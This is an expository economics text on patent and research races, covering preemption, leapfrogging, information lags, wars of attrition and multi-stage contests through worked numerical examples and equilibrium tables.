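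Fudenberg and colleagues raise this problem in their concluding remarks. They write that once firms may differ in efficiency, it is no longer reasonable to assume that each knows the other's payoffs. Firms might then compete for a time even where leapfrogging is impossible, until the less efficient or less motivated ones give up. The authors did not work this out for their own race, but two of them, Fudenberg and Tirole, developed the idea for firms already selling in a market. In *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (1986), each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's. The longer the rival stays, the more likely it is to have low costs, and each firm has to decide how long to hold out.

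In a war of attrition, each side pays to stay in and the first to quit loses the prize. The early weeks of the 1983 race resemble one, since both firms are losing money and each would gain if the other left. But private information does not always lead to a long fight. In *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (2005), Myatt studied two players who each know only how much they themselves value the prize. He found that the player expected to be weaker almost always quits at once, even if she values the prize more. His later paper, *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (2025), reports that even a small difference in perceived strength has a large effect. A firm that merely looks slightly weaker could then be in the same position as one known to be slightly behind.

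Myatt's players quit instantly only in a limiting case. To get a single equilibrium, he adds a complication, such as a distant deadline or a small chance that a player will be forced to fight forever, and then shrinks it to nothing. If the complication stays a fixed size, players who look nearly equal do fight.

A small doubt has much the same effect in the research race. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the follower is stubborn and will never quit. If every ordinary follower quit at once, any follower still present a day later would have to be stubborn. The leader would then quit rather than lose 1.05, so an ordinary follower would gain by staying for that day, and immediate exit is no longer certain.

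At least 98% of followers still leave at once, though. The leader expects to gain at least 1.33 against an ordinary follower, so it will stay unless it thinks the chance that its rival is stubborn is above about 56%. Seeing the follower stay can raise the leader's estimate from 1% to 56% only if nearly all ordinary followers would have quit by then. A 1% chance of stubbornness therefore barely weakens epsilon-preemption, but a leader that already thought its rival was more likely than not to be stubborn might leave first. Fudenberg and Koh find that such doubts can also keep both firms in the race until the disaster occurs, if firms have too little trust that their rival is rational and learn of its exit only after a delay.

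Predicting how uninformed rivals will behave is also difficult because the ordinary war of attrition has infinitely many equilibria when both sides have private information, as Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) show in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*. For instance, if valuations follow an exponential distribution, one player holds out nine times as long as an opponent with the same valuation in one equilibrium, and the roles are reversed in another. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero argue that players who never quit make the outcome unique only if there is an upper limit on what the prize could be worth. Myatt claims uniqueness without that restriction, so the theory does not yet settle who leaves and when.

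### Firms that can change their pace

A follower in the 1983 example cannot work harder to catch up, but Fudenberg and colleagues say the result does not depend on this restriction. In another of their examples, firms can choose between two speeds, and a small lead is still decisive as long as the leader sees the follower's work without delay.

Doraszelski let firms vary their effort continuously and found that the follower often spends more than the leader. In one of his cases, the hazard rate equals the firm's stock of knowledge, just as it equals experience in the example above, and the follower spends more than the leader at every point in the race. Doraszelski attributes this to what he calls the pure knowledge effect. A firm's existing knowledge keeps improving its chances, so a firm with more knowledge can do less new work.

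This follower stays in the race even though it never overtakes the leader. In Doraszelski's model, knowledge grows without luck and firms with equal knowledge make equal efforts, so the gap shrinks but never reverses. In this case a firm with less knowledge also has a lower hazard rate, so the follower is always the less likely winner. This is an exception to the 1983 paper's rule that a follower must have some hope of becoming the favourite.

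The cost of staying in the race explains this. In the 1983 model, a firm pays the full cost of research or leaves. In Doraszelski's main cases, effort *u* costs *u*²/2, so a firm that does no new work pays nothing and may still make the discovery from its existing knowledge. Even the loser receives a fifth of the prize, because patent protection is imperfect. No firm can lose money by staying in with little effort, so the room-for-one condition cannot hold.

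Epsilon-preemption is therefore more plausible where research has a high minimum cost. A drug company cannot run a tenth of a clinical trial and wait to see what happens, while a few people may be able to continue a software project for very little money. Where the minimum cost is high but firms can also speed up, the leader can protect its lead by matching any burst of effort from the follower, as long as it learns of the burst before the follower overtakes it.

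## When rivals' work is seen only after a delay

In their third example, Fudenberg and colleagues keep the outcome of research certain but let each firm learn of its rival's work one period late. This delay, called the information lag, lets a follower that is slightly behind catch up before the leader can respond.

### Two speeds and one period's delay

The first firm to accumulate *N* units of experience makes the invention and receives a patent worth *V*. In each period, a firm can do nothing, buy one unit of experience for *c*₁, or buy two units for *c*₂. Buying two units in one period costs more than twice as much as buying one (*c*₂ > 2*c*₁), so a firm without a rival would always buy one at a time. Both firms choose at the same time, and each knows how much experience its rival had at the end of the last period but not what the rival is doing now.

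If both firms reach *N* in the same period, the one with more experience gets the patent, and if their experience is equal, each has a one-half chance of getting it. The model has no discounting, but firms are assumed to prefer earning the same profit sooner. Another assumption is that *V*/2 is greater than *c*₂, so an even chance at the patent is worth the cost of one period of fast work.

The rest of this section uses a prize of 20 and calls each unit of experience a step. Slow work, or walking, costs 1 per step, and fast work, or sprinting, costs 3 for two steps. A firm six steps from the finish with no rival would walk for six periods and spend 6, for a net gain of 14.

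### Firms that are level

Suppose each firm has one step left. Walking is enough to finish, but a firm that walks while its rival sprints ends up with less experience and loses the patent. Sprinting is also better against a rival that walks, because for an extra cost of 2 it makes winning the prize of 20 certain instead of an even chance. Both firms therefore sprint, and each has an expected payoff of 7, which is half the prize minus the cost of one sprint.

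With two steps left, both sprint and finish together, so a level race is again worth 7 to each. With three steps left, both sprint once to reach the last step, so the value is 7 minus 3, or 4. The other values follow in the same way.

| Steps left for each firm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit of each firm | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

When two firms are level with six steps left, each sprints three times. Together they spend 18 on a prize worth 20. They would do much better if both walked, since each would spend 6 and expect to gain 4. But if one firm walks, the other can sprint into the lead, and a one-step lead is worth far more than a tie.

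In the one-bid race of Dasgupta and Stiglitz, two equal firms had to randomize because either could always outbid the other by a small sum. Here, firms can take at most two steps a period, so neither can outpace a rival that is already sprinting. This limit lets both firms settle on a definite plan.

When the firms are level and this close to the finish, both sprint with certainty. They both spend because neither can see the other's choice before making its own. If they took turns and saw each move, as in the race Vickers studied with Harris, whichever moved first would win and the other would spend nothing. Vickers thought that simultaneous effort in this model depended on mixed strategies and was "not due to any basic economic reason." That is wrong for these level firms, but it is a fairer objection when one firm is a step behind, because the firms then have to randomize.

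### One step behind

Suppose the leader is three steps from the finish and the follower is four. If the follower sprints while the leader walks, both have two steps left. If both sprint, the follower is still one step behind. The table shows what each combination of walking and sprinting is worth to the leader and then to the follower, including everything that happens later.

| | Follower quits | Follower sprints |
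|---|---|---|
| Leader walks | 17, 0 | 6, 4 |
| Leader sprints | 16, 0 | 14, −3 |

The −3 in the bottom right corner is based on the assumption that the follower's position after a failed sprint is worth nothing, which the proof below confirms. The follower never walks, because it would pay 1 and still be behind.

No pair of definite plans is stable. If the follower were certain to quit, the leader would walk, since that is the cheapest way to win. The follower would then do better to sprint and draw level. If the leader expected a sprint, it would sprint too, and the follower would quit to avoid wasting its money. The leader would then prefer to walk again.

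In equilibrium, each firm randomizes with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. Suppose the leader walks with probability *p*. A sprint costs the follower 3 and, if the leader walks, brings it into a level race worth 7. The follower is indifferent when 7*p* = 3, so the leader walks with probability 3/7.

Let *q* be the chance that the follower quits. Walking earns the leader 17*q* + 6(1 − *q*), and sprinting earns it 16*q* + 14(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is 8/9. The follower draws level only if it sprints and the leader walks, which has a probability of 1/9 × 3/7 = 1/21, or about 5%.

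If both sprint, which happens about 6% of the time, the leader has one step left and the follower has two. The follower then has another small chance to catch up. Its overall chance of winning the patent is a little under 3%.

The possibility of being caught lowers the leader's expected gain by more than these odds suggest. With no rival, the leader would gain 17 from three steps out. Here it expects 15.8, because it sprints more than half the time, usually against a follower that has already given up. It cannot avoid this extra spending because it learns that the follower has quit only a period later.

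### Two steps behind

A follower two steps behind cannot catch up in one period unless the leader stands still. If it sprints while the leader walks, it pays 3 to end up one step behind, a position worth zero on average. So it quits with certainty, and the leader walks to the finish.

In the model, a firm that has stopped can start again, but it has no reason to if its rival moved ahead during the pause.

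In Proposition 3 of the paper, level firms sprint if the finish is near enough and otherwise randomize. If the finish is near enough, a follower one step behind randomizes between quitting and sprinting, while the leader randomizes between walking and sprinting. A follower two or more steps behind always quits.

### The proof by induction

The proof starts with a leader that has one step left and shows that whatever holds there also holds one step farther back. Let *W*(*a*, *b*) be the expected profit of a firm with *a* steps left when its rival has *b*. Let *n*(*k*) be the number of sprints needed to cover *k* steps, which is *k*/2 rounded up. Fudenberg and colleagues carry three claims along from one distance to the next:

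- A one-step lead is worth at least *V*/2 more than a tie, so *W*(*k*, *k*+1) − *W*(*k*+1, *k*+1) ≥ *V*/2.
- A follower's expected profit is zero, and it quits if it is two or more steps behind.
- A level race is worth *W*(*k*, *k*) = *V*/2 − *n*(*k*)*c*₂ to each firm.

When the leader has one step left and the follower two, the leader can guarantee itself the patent by sprinting, for a profit of *V* − *c*₂. It sometimes sprints in equilibrium, so its position must be worth that profit. A level race with two steps left is worth *V*/2 − *c*₂, which is *V*/2 less. In the example, the difference is 17 − 7 = 10.

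Now suppose the three claims hold whenever the leader has *k* steps or fewer, and consider a leader with *k*+1 steps. There are again three possible gaps.

If the firms are level and the rival sprints, a firm that walks falls behind, and by the second claim it has paid *c*₁ for nothing. A firm that sprints stays level and makes a profit. If the rival walks, sprinting brings a one-step lead instead of a tie. By the first claim, this is worth at least *V*/2, which is more than the extra cost of sprinting. So sprinting beats walking in both cases. Standing still is also worse, because it lets the rival move ahead or, if the rival also stands still, passes up a lead. Both firms therefore sprint, which proves the third claim for *k*+1 steps.

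If the follower is one step behind, the firms randomize for the reasons in the example. The follower is indifferent when the leader walks with probability

*p* = *c*₂ / *W*(*k*, *k*)

and, if the leader has at least two steps left, the leader is indifferent when the follower sprints with probability

1 − *q* = (*c*₂ − 2*c*₁) / (*W*(*k*−1, *k*) − *W*(*k*, *k*) − *c*₁)

In the example, *k* is 2, and the formulas give 3/7 and 1/(17 − 7 − 1) = 1/9. Since the follower is willing to quit and quitting earns nothing, its expected profit is zero. The leader could guarantee itself the patent by sprinting all the way, so its position is worth at least *V* − *n*(*k*+1)*c*₂. This bound is enough to prove the first claim at the next distance.

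If the follower is two or more steps behind, the leader will at least walk, because standing still would risk a tie and, by the first claim, a tie is worth much less than a lead. The follower will then still be behind in the next period, however hard it works, and the leader will have *k* steps left or fewer. By the second claim, that position is worth nothing to the follower, so it spends nothing. All three claims therefore hold for *k*+1 steps, and the same argument extends them to *k*+2.

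### Far from the finish

The argument extends to greater distances until a level race becomes unprofitable for two firms that sprint all the way. In the example, this happens beyond six steps, because a fourth sprint would raise each firm's cost to 12, which is more than half of the prize of 20. Given the odds at each distance, a follower one step behind gives up slightly sooner.

| Steps left for the leader | Chance the leader walks | Chance the follower quits | Chance the follower draws level in this period |
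|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 43% | 92% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 43% | 89% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 75% | 92% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 75% | 91% | 7.0% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

When the leader has six steps left, the follower could still draw level by sprinting if the leader walks. But drawing level would cost it 3, and a level race with five steps left is worth only 1, so the follower quits and the leader is safe. A small lead is more decisive early in this race than late, because the follower still has most of the race's high cost to pay.

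The same calculation explains how two level firms behave when they start farther back. A prize of 20 is on the border between two cases in the paper's appendix, so this example uses 19. With eight steps left, each firm sprints with probability 80%, walks with probability 12% and does nothing with probability 8%. About a third of the time, one firm is ahead after the first period. The other then quits, even if the gap is a single step, and the leader walks the rest of the way. Most of the time, both firms sprint, are still level with six steps left, and keep sprinting to the finish.

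Each firm's expected profit from this race is zero, although a firm with no rival would gain 11. The paper describes the typical pattern as a burst of research followed by the emergence of a monopolist, and notes that the burst uses up the monopoly profit on average. In the example, the monopolist often emerges only at the finishing line.

The other case in the appendix arises when a level race at the last profitable distance is worth more than the cost of one slow step. With *c*₁ at 1 and *c*₂ at 3, a prize of 21 meets this condition. There may then be more than one equilibrium, and in some of them one of two level firms expects a profit while the other expects none. A follower two steps behind still always quits.

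### Deficit, speed and lag

A follower stays in this race only if its deficit is no larger than what it could make up before the leader can see and respond. While the leader walks, a sprinting follower gains one step per period, and the leader finds out at the end of the period. The largest tolerable deficit is therefore

(follower's top speed − leader's ordinary speed) × information lag

which is (2 − 1) × 1, or one step, in the example. If a leader does a month's worth of work each month, a follower can work at most twice as fast, and news takes six months to arrive, then a follower six months behind may still compete. A follower a year behind gives up.

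The rule gives the largest deficit at which a follower might stay in the race, but a follower within that limit may still quit. Catching up has to be worth the cost of the sprint, and with six steps left it was not. The follower also has to make up the whole deficit before the leader responds, because in this model a follower that is still behind when the leader sees its progress has an expected profit of zero.

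Fudenberg and colleagues then cut the lag in half. In each half-length period, a firm can now buy half a unit of experience for *c*₁/2 or a whole unit for *c*₂/2. Its speeds and costs per unit of time are unchanged, but its rival sees its progress twice as often. A sprinting follower gains only half a unit before the leader finds out, so the deficit it can tolerate falls to half a unit. A follower with three units of experience to the leader's four, which had a 5% chance of drawing level in the next period under the longer lag, now quits at once.

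The next table keeps the leader three units from the finish and places the follower at the largest deficit that it would tolerate.

| Information lag | Largest tolerable deficit | Chance the leader sprints | Chance the follower sprints | Chance the follower draws level in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit | 57% | 11% | 4.8% |
| ½ | ½ unit | 73% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| ¼ | ¼ unit | 86% | 2.2% | 0.3% |

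As the lag shrinks, even a follower within the tolerable deficit almost always quits. A sprint costs less when the period is shorter, so the leader has to sprint more often to keep the follower from sprinting every time. The leader also gains less by walking for one period, so a very small chance of a challenge is enough to make it sprint.

As the lag approaches zero, any follower that is behind at all drops out, which is epsilon-preemption. For any deficit, however small, there is a lag short enough that the follower could not catch up before the leader notices. Vickers compares this to the vanishing of the trigger zones in the race model he developed with Harris. Only firms that are exactly level keep competing, and a shorter lag does not reduce their spending. Two firms six units from the finish still spend 18 between them if the lag is a quarter of its original length.

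The convergence depends on halving the work a firm can do in each period when the period itself is halved, which keeps the firm's top speed the same. If a firm could still buy two whole units in half the time, a shorter lag would not reduce the ground it could make up unseen. The result therefore needs some limit on how fast money can buy progress, as Harris and Vickers's result does.

Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of research that could cause a disaster, research goes too far by an amount of the same order as the average delay, provided firms learn quickly enough that a rival has stopped. A delay can also help the leading firm. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), AI firms' internal progress becomes visible only after a delay, and a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

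An information lag differs from the time research takes to produce results. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) study races with the second kind of delay and give the example of new drugs, which take a median of 7.3 years to get from the first human trial to marketing authorization. A firm in such a race has to wait to learn about its own project, whereas each firm in the 1983 model always knows its own progress and is late only in learning about its rival's.

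### What a larger prize does

When a follower is two or more steps behind, its position has zero value no matter how much the patent is worth, so it quits.

When firms are level, a larger prize makes the expensive part of the race longer. If the prize rises from 20 to 28, a level race remains profitable for up to eight steps of sprinting instead of six. The extra effort duplicates work. Two level firms with six steps left spend 18 between them and finish in three periods, while a single firm would spend 6 and finish in six. The competition does more harm than good unless getting the invention three periods sooner is worth at least 12 to society. The paper reaches the same judgment about a larger reward in its model, with the same exception for the benefits of speed.

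A larger prize also widens the range over which a follower one step behind competes. With a prize of 20, the follower gives up if the leader has six steps left. With a prize of 28, it may keep competing when the leader has six or even seven steps left, because drawing level is worth more than the 3 it costs.

When the leader has three steps left, a distance at which the follower was already competing, the delay makes the leader sprint 73% of the time instead of 57%. A level race with two steps left is now worth 11 instead of 7, so the follower would be more tempted to sprint if the leader's odds stayed the same. The leader removes that temptation by cutting its chance of walking from 3/7 to 3/11.

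Fudenberg and colleagues add, without giving the calculation, that a larger reward also raises the follower's expected effort and makes leapfrogging more likely. Their formula does not support this for a fixed position. When the prize rises to 28, the chance that the follower sprints falls from 1/9 to 1/13, and the chance that it draws level falls from 4.8% to 2.1%. Both chances also fall at each of the other four distances where the follower competes with a prize of 20.

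This is because the follower's chance of sprinting must keep the leader indifferent, not the follower. A leader with more to lose from a tie will sprint in response to a smaller threat, so the follower sprints less often in equilibrium. The paper's statement is true of positions where the follower previously gave up, such as the one with six steps left, where its chance of sprinting rises from zero to about 6%. A larger prize therefore lets followers compete over more of the race, but they try to catch up less often in the part where they already competed.

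### Why the follower expects no profit

In this model, being able to draw level is worth nothing to the follower. If sprinting were profitable on average, the follower would always sprint, so the leader would too, and the follower's effort would be wasted. If sprinting lost money on average, the follower would always quit, and the leader would relax and become easy to catch. The only stable outcome is for the follower to break even on average when it sprints. With the leader three steps out, the follower's expected payoff from sprinting is 7 × 3/7 − 3 = 0.

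This holds even if the patent is worth 2,000 and the costs are still 1 and 3. A level race with two steps left is then worth 997 to each firm, and a follower one step behind could reach it by spending 3 if the leader walked. But the leader walks with probability only 3/997, so the follower's expected gain is still zero, and a follower two steps behind will not spend even 3 to pursue the prize.

That conclusion depends heavily on the odds that the leader will walk. If the follower thought there was a 1% chance of this, it would earn about 7 on average by sprinting and would certainly try. Small mistakes about a rival's plans matter little when the prize is 20, but they can overturn the result when the prize is very large. The zero-profit result is therefore more convincing for close contests over modest prizes.

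"Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races" does not insist on the epsilon-preemption result. It argues that the follower should have a positive expected profit if discovery is uncertain enough and the information lag is long enough. The argument uses Lee and Wilde's memoryless race, in which each firm chooses its rate of spending once. Firms that never learn what their rivals are doing are in much the same position, so this model describes a race with an infinite lag. More than one firm can make a profit in it, and the paper says that this would still be possible with experience and a head start added.

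Uncertainty gives a follower something to gain while it is still behind. Suppose each period of slow work, in addition to its ordinary progress, gave a firm a 10% chance of finding a shortcut that completed the invention at once. If the leader were still far from the finish, a follower well behind it would pay 1 for a chance worth nearly 2, so it would not need to catch up to cover its costs.

The lag matters because a leader that sees a follower still at work can speed up, which leaves the follower less time for a lucky discovery. If firms can raise their effort far enough, the authors argue, competition may use up the whole value of the prize, and even a random race may then support only one firm. A leader that learns nothing until the race is over cannot respond. The authors do not calculate how much uncertainty or how long a lag the follower would need, and say only that the answer should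 also depend on how experience affects the hazard rate.

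## Research in uncertain stages

In the second of their three examples, Fudenberg and colleagues examine a race in which a follower can overtake the leader by being the first to make a preliminary invention.

### A lucky breakthrough

In the first stage, each firm looks for a preliminary invention, or breakthrough. In the second, it develops a design it can patent. Research costs *c*₁ per unit of time in the first stage and *c*₂ in the second. The hazard rate is μ in the first stage and θ in the second, and each may rise with experience in that stage. As in the paper's first example, firms work at one fixed pace or quit for good, and one of them starts earlier. Everyone learns of a breakthrough as soon as it happens, although in practice a firm might hide it.

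While both firms are in the first stage, the one that started earlier is more likely to make the breakthrough. If its rival makes it first, the rival can start on the patent while the former leader still has a whole stage to complete. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that this sudden change may make the former leader quit.

Suppose the patent is worth 14, and second-stage research costs 4 a year and has a hazard rate of 1 a year. A firm that is alone in the second stage needs a year on average, so its position is worth 10. If both firms are there, the race lasts half a year on average, and each spends 2 for an even chance of winning 14. The position is then worth 5 to each. The general formulas, with a patent worth *V* and a discount rate *r*, are

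*M* = (θ*V* − *c*₂)/(*r* + θ) for a firm alone

*W* = (θ*V* − *c*₂)/(*r* + 2θ) for each of two firms

Now let first-stage research cost 8 a year, with a constant hazard rate of 1 a year. A lone firm spends 8 on average to reach a position worth 10, so it gains 2. If both firms stay until one has the patent, each loses 1 on average, so only one firm can stay in the race and expect a profit.

Both firms still compete at the start. Once one makes the breakthrough, the other quits, because it would have to spend 8 on average to reach a position worth only 5. Each firm can foresee this, but competing is still worthwhile because it expects to spend 4 in the first stage for an even chance of a position worth 10, an average gain of 1. One firm preempts the other only when it makes the breakthrough, and either firm could make it first.

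### Three possible outcomes

A head start is worthless in that example because the hazard rate is constant in both stages. In Proposition 2, the first-stage hazard rate rises with experience, and only the second-stage rate is constant. A firm whose rival has already made the breakthrough may then have enough experience to make it worth continuing. The break-even level, ω̄, solves

∫₀^∞ exp(−(*r* + θ)*s* − ∫₀^*s* μ(ω̄ + τ) dτ) [μ(ω̄ + *s*)*W* − *c*₁] d*s* = 0

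A breakthrough here would only bring the firm level, so it is competing for *W*. If the hazard rate never rises enough for μ*W* to exceed *c*₁, no amount of experience is sufficient and ω̄ is infinite.

The race has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. The leader keeps working unless the follower makes the breakthrough before the leader has accumulated ω̄ of experience. Depending on the costs and hazard rates, the follower does one of three things:

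- It quits at the start, which is epsilon-preemption.
- It competes until the leader's experience reaches ω̄ and then quits, if neither firm has made the breakthrough.
- It competes for as long as the race lasts, unless the leader makes the breakthrough before the follower's own experience reaches ω̄.

In an example of immediate exit, the second stage is unchanged and the first-stage hazard rate equals a firm's experience in years. If first-stage research costs 7 a year, ω̄ is about a year. If two nearly equal firms both competed, each would expect to lose more than 1.6, so the follower quits at the start, even though it would have had almost an even chance of making the breakthrough first and might have driven the leader out. The possibility of leapfrogging is therefore not enough to keep a follower in the race.

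If first-stage research costs 4.6 a year instead, both firms compete and ω̄ is just under six months. The race still has room for only one firm, since each would lose about 0.12 on average if both always stayed until the patent. But a firm that falls a stage behind in the first six months can limit its losses by leaving, so each expects to gain about 0.15.

The follower quits at a set date only if the leader has a substantial head start. By definition, a firm with experience ω̄ breaks even against a rival that has already made the breakthrough, so it expects a profit against one that has not. A follower only a day behind when the leader reaches ω̄ has nearly the same prospects, so it stays. If the lead is very small, the follower therefore either quits immediately or stays at least until someone makes a breakthrough.

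A late breakthrough is worth less to the follower than an early one. In the example with a cost of 4.6, a breakthrough is worth 10 if it comes early enough to make the leader quit. Just after the leader passes ω̄, it is worth only 7.6, because the leader would stay and try to catch up. Its value then falls toward 5 as the leader becomes more likely to succeed. Fudenberg and colleagues compare this to a race for a patent that will lose its value when a substitute product appears.

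In the reverse case, the hazard rate is constant in the first stage and rises with experience in the second. Both firms then compete in the first stage, even if the race has room for only one. After one firm makes the breakthrough, the other either leaves at once or gives itself a limited time to catch up.

### When firms choose their effort

Grossman and Shapiro let firms in a two-stage race choose how hard to work. A firm's effort *e* is its hazard rate in its current stage, and effort costs *c*(*e*) per unit of time. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. The two stages are equally difficult, and each firm always knows which stage its rival has reached.

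Let *U*₁₁ be the value of the race to each firm when both have made the breakthrough, *U*₁₀ its value to a leader that has made it alone, *U*₀₁ its value to that leader's rival, and *U*₀₀ its value to each firm at the start. The same subscripts apply to effort. For a prize worth *V* and a discount rate *r*, the values are

*U*₁₁ = (*e*₁₁*V* − *c*(*e*₁₁)) / (*r* + 2*e*₁₁)

*U*₁₀ = (*e*₁₀*V* + *e*₀₁*U*₁₁ − *c*(*e*₁₀)) / (*r* + *e*₁₀ + *e*₀₁)

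*U*₀₁ = (*e*₀₁*U*₁₁ − *c*(*e*₀₁)) / (*r* + *e*₁₀ + *e*₀₁)

*U*₀₀ = (*e*₀₀(*U*₁₀ + *U*₀₁) − *c*(*e*₀₀)) / (*r* + 2*e*₀₀)

Each firm chooses the effort at which the marginal cost of effort, *c*′(*e*), equals its gain from completing its current stage. This gain is *V* − *U*₁₁ when both firms are in the second stage, *V* − *U*₁₀ for a leader, *U*₁₁ − *U*₀₁ for a follower and *U*₁₀ − *U*₀₀ at the start.

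In his thesis, Vickers solved a race of this kind with no discounting and an effort cost of *e*²/2. The marginal cost of effort is *e*, so with a prize worth 1, a firm's effort equals its gain from completing a stage.

If both firms have made the breakthrough, the value equation reduces to *U*₁₁ = 1/2 − *e*₁₁/4. Since *e*₁₁ is also 1 − *U*₁₁, each firm's effort is 2/3 and its position is worth 1/3. If only one has made it, we can write *a* for the leader's effort and *b* for the follower's. Substituting *U*₁₀ = 1 − *a* and *U*₀₁ = 1/3 − *b* into the value equations gives

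*b*(2/3 − *a*) = *a*²/2

*a*(1/3 − *b*) = *b*²/2

The solution is *a* ≈ 0.38 and *b* ≈ 0.25. At the start, each firm's effort is two-thirds of the difference between leading and following, or about 0.36.

| State of the race | Effort | Value of the position |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has made the breakthrough | 0.36 each | 0.26 each |
| One firm has made it: leader | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| One firm has made it: follower | 0.25 | 0.08 |
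| Both firms have made it | 0.67 each | 0.33 each |

When one firm makes the breakthrough, its rival slows down but stays in the race. The follower has a probability of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.38), or about 40%, of completing its stage before the leader finishes. If it does, the two firms are level, with equal chances of winning, and both work much harder than before. Overall, the follower wins the prize about one time in five.

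Grossman and Shapiro prove part of this pattern for any effort cost that rises in the way they assume. They show that the leader works harder than the follower, that both work harder if the follower catches up, and that tied firms work harder in the second stage than in the first.

They find no general rule for how firms respond to the first breakthrough. Being closer to the prize makes effort more worthwhile for a leader that discounts the future, but the leader also faces less competition. In their simulations where the follower stayed in the race, the leader usually sped up and the follower never did.

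In theory, however, a follower can speed up. Suppose a hazard rate of 1 costs nothing, a hazard rate of 2 costs 3.2 per unit of time, and the prize is worth 12. In one equilibrium, both firms work slowly until one makes the breakthrough, and then both switch to the faster pace. Once the leader has sped up, the follower does too, because it would have too little chance of catching up at the slower pace. Grossman and Shapiro use a two-speed example of this kind to show that this can happen.

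### When the follower quits

The follower in Vickers's example never quits because a very small effort costs almost nothing. Grossman and Shapiro add a fixed cost, *f*, that a firm must pay per unit of time to stay in the race. The follower then stays only if *U*₁₁, the value of drawing level, exceeds the lowest average cost of a breakthrough. A firm with hazard rate *e* needs 1/*e* units of time on average to make a breakthrough, so this lowest cost is the minimum of *c*(*e*)/*e*.

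If we add a fixed cost to the example, so that *c*(*e*) = *f* + *e*²/2, the lowest average cost of a breakthrough is √(2*f*). When *f* is 0.01, this cost is 0.14 and drawing level is worth 0.32, so a follower one stage behind stays in the race. When *f* is 0.05, a breakthrough costs at least 0.32 on average but drawing level is worth only 0.29, so the follower quits. The leader then reduces its effort from 0.52 to 0.32 because it no longer has to hurry.

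In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, the follower is most likely to quit if fixed costs are high, the prize is small, extra effort quickly becomes expensive, or firms discount the future heavily. This agrees with the earlier finding that a minimum cost of staying in the race makes preemption more likely.

Even with a high fixed cost, a lead smaller than a full stage has no effect in this model. Each stage is memoryless, so two firms both still looking for the breakthrough are level, however long each has looked. The model can therefore explain why a follower quits after a rival's breakthrough, but it cannot be used to test whether an arbitrarily small lead is decisive.

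### How discouragement grows with the lead

To compare larger leads, Vickers extended the example to three stages. In the following table, the leader always has one stage left and there is no fixed cost.

| Follower's deficit | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Follower's chance of winning | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% | 0.33 |
| One stage | 0.38 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.08 |
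| Two stages | 0.17 | 0.07 | 6% | 0.01 |

Both firms ease off as the gap widens, but the follower does so faster. Falling behind therefore still discourages the follower, as in epsilon-preemption, but the follower reduces its effort instead of quitting at any gap. With a small fixed cost, the follower does quit if the gap is large enough. When *f* is 0.01, a follower one stage behind stays, as above, but a follower two stages behind quits, because moving up one stage would cost at least 0.14 on average and bring it to a position worth only 0.06.

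The main model in *Racing with Uncertainty* has a different winning rule and is one-dimensional, meaning that only the gap between the firms matters. Harris and Vickers find that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both efforts rise as the gap narrows. Under certain conditions, they find the same in a two-dimensional race, where each firm's own position matters.

Vickers's thesis contains a one-dimensional race that he calls a tug-of-war, in which the first firm to get a given number of stages ahead wins. With the same effort cost as before, a firm that is *n* stages ahead makes an effort of

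*e*_*n* = *e*₀ × 2^(−*n*(*n*−1)/2)

where *e*₀ is its effort when the firms are level and *n* is negative for a firm that is behind. The leader's effort is 2^*n* times the follower's. A leader one stage ahead is therefore twice as likely as the follower to complete the next stage, and a leader three stages ahead is eight times as likely.

These advantages add up quickly. If winning requires a very large lead, a firm one stage ahead eventually wins about 80% of the time, a firm two stages ahead 96%, and a firm three stages ahead 99.5%. These odds are almost the same whether the required lead is ten stages or a thousand, so a three-stage lead nearly decides the contest even when a firm needs a lead of 100 stages to win.

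Vickers observes that if we divide a fixed winning margin into more and more stages, both firms' efforts at any given lead fall toward zero. The lead needed to discourage a follower shrinks as a share of the total distance. The outcome approaches epsilon-preemption, although the follower never formally quits. He warns that few real competitions are tugs-of-war, and a patent race usually has a fixed finish.

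Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, study discouragement in a more general model. Two players compete in a series of battles, and whoever tries harder in a battle is more likely to win it. In a tug-of-war, the trailing player's effort dwindles as the lead grows, and the leader becomes almost certain to win further battles, even if the leader still needs many more wins.

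They trace this partly to exchangeability, meaning that the number of past wins matters but their order does not. An early win then counts for as long as the contest lasts, and a leader can keep adding to its advantage. In any contest with this property, the players' total spending stays below the value of the prize, and the gap does not shrink to zero as the contest gets longer. In Vickers's tug-of-war, two firms that are level spend a third of the prize if the lead required to win is one stage, and the share approaches about 61% as the required lead grows.

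Discouragement is much weaker if a single loss can wipe out a lead. Deng and colleagues give the example of a contest won by the first player to win *K* battles in a row. If *K* is ten, a player with nine straight wins starts again after one loss. As *K* grows, total spending approaches the full value of the prize. The same can happen in a tug-of-war that may return to its starting position after any battle.

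A research race is more like the ordinary tug-of-war when early results remain useful, and more like a contest with resets when a new technique can make everyone's earlier work obsolete. Deng and colleagues show that, in general, spending approaches the full prize only if the leader still has good reason to compete and its lead is likely enough to be reversed.

### Knowledge that builds up within a stage

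In these stage models, the follower works less than the leader because a firm that has completed more stages is closer to the prize and gains more from its next success. If knowledge also accumulates between successes, the pure knowledge effect that Doraszelski describes works in the opposite direction, because it lets the leader reduce its effort.

In every case he solved in which the hazard rate rises in proportion to knowledge (ψ = 1 in his formula), the follower outspent the leader throughout the race. In one of these cases, the leader starts with 1.5 times the level of knowledge at which both firms would eventually settle, and the follower starts with none. If the race ended almost immediately, the follower would have a 14% chance of having won. Because it works harder and narrows the gap, its chance over the whole race is about 28%.

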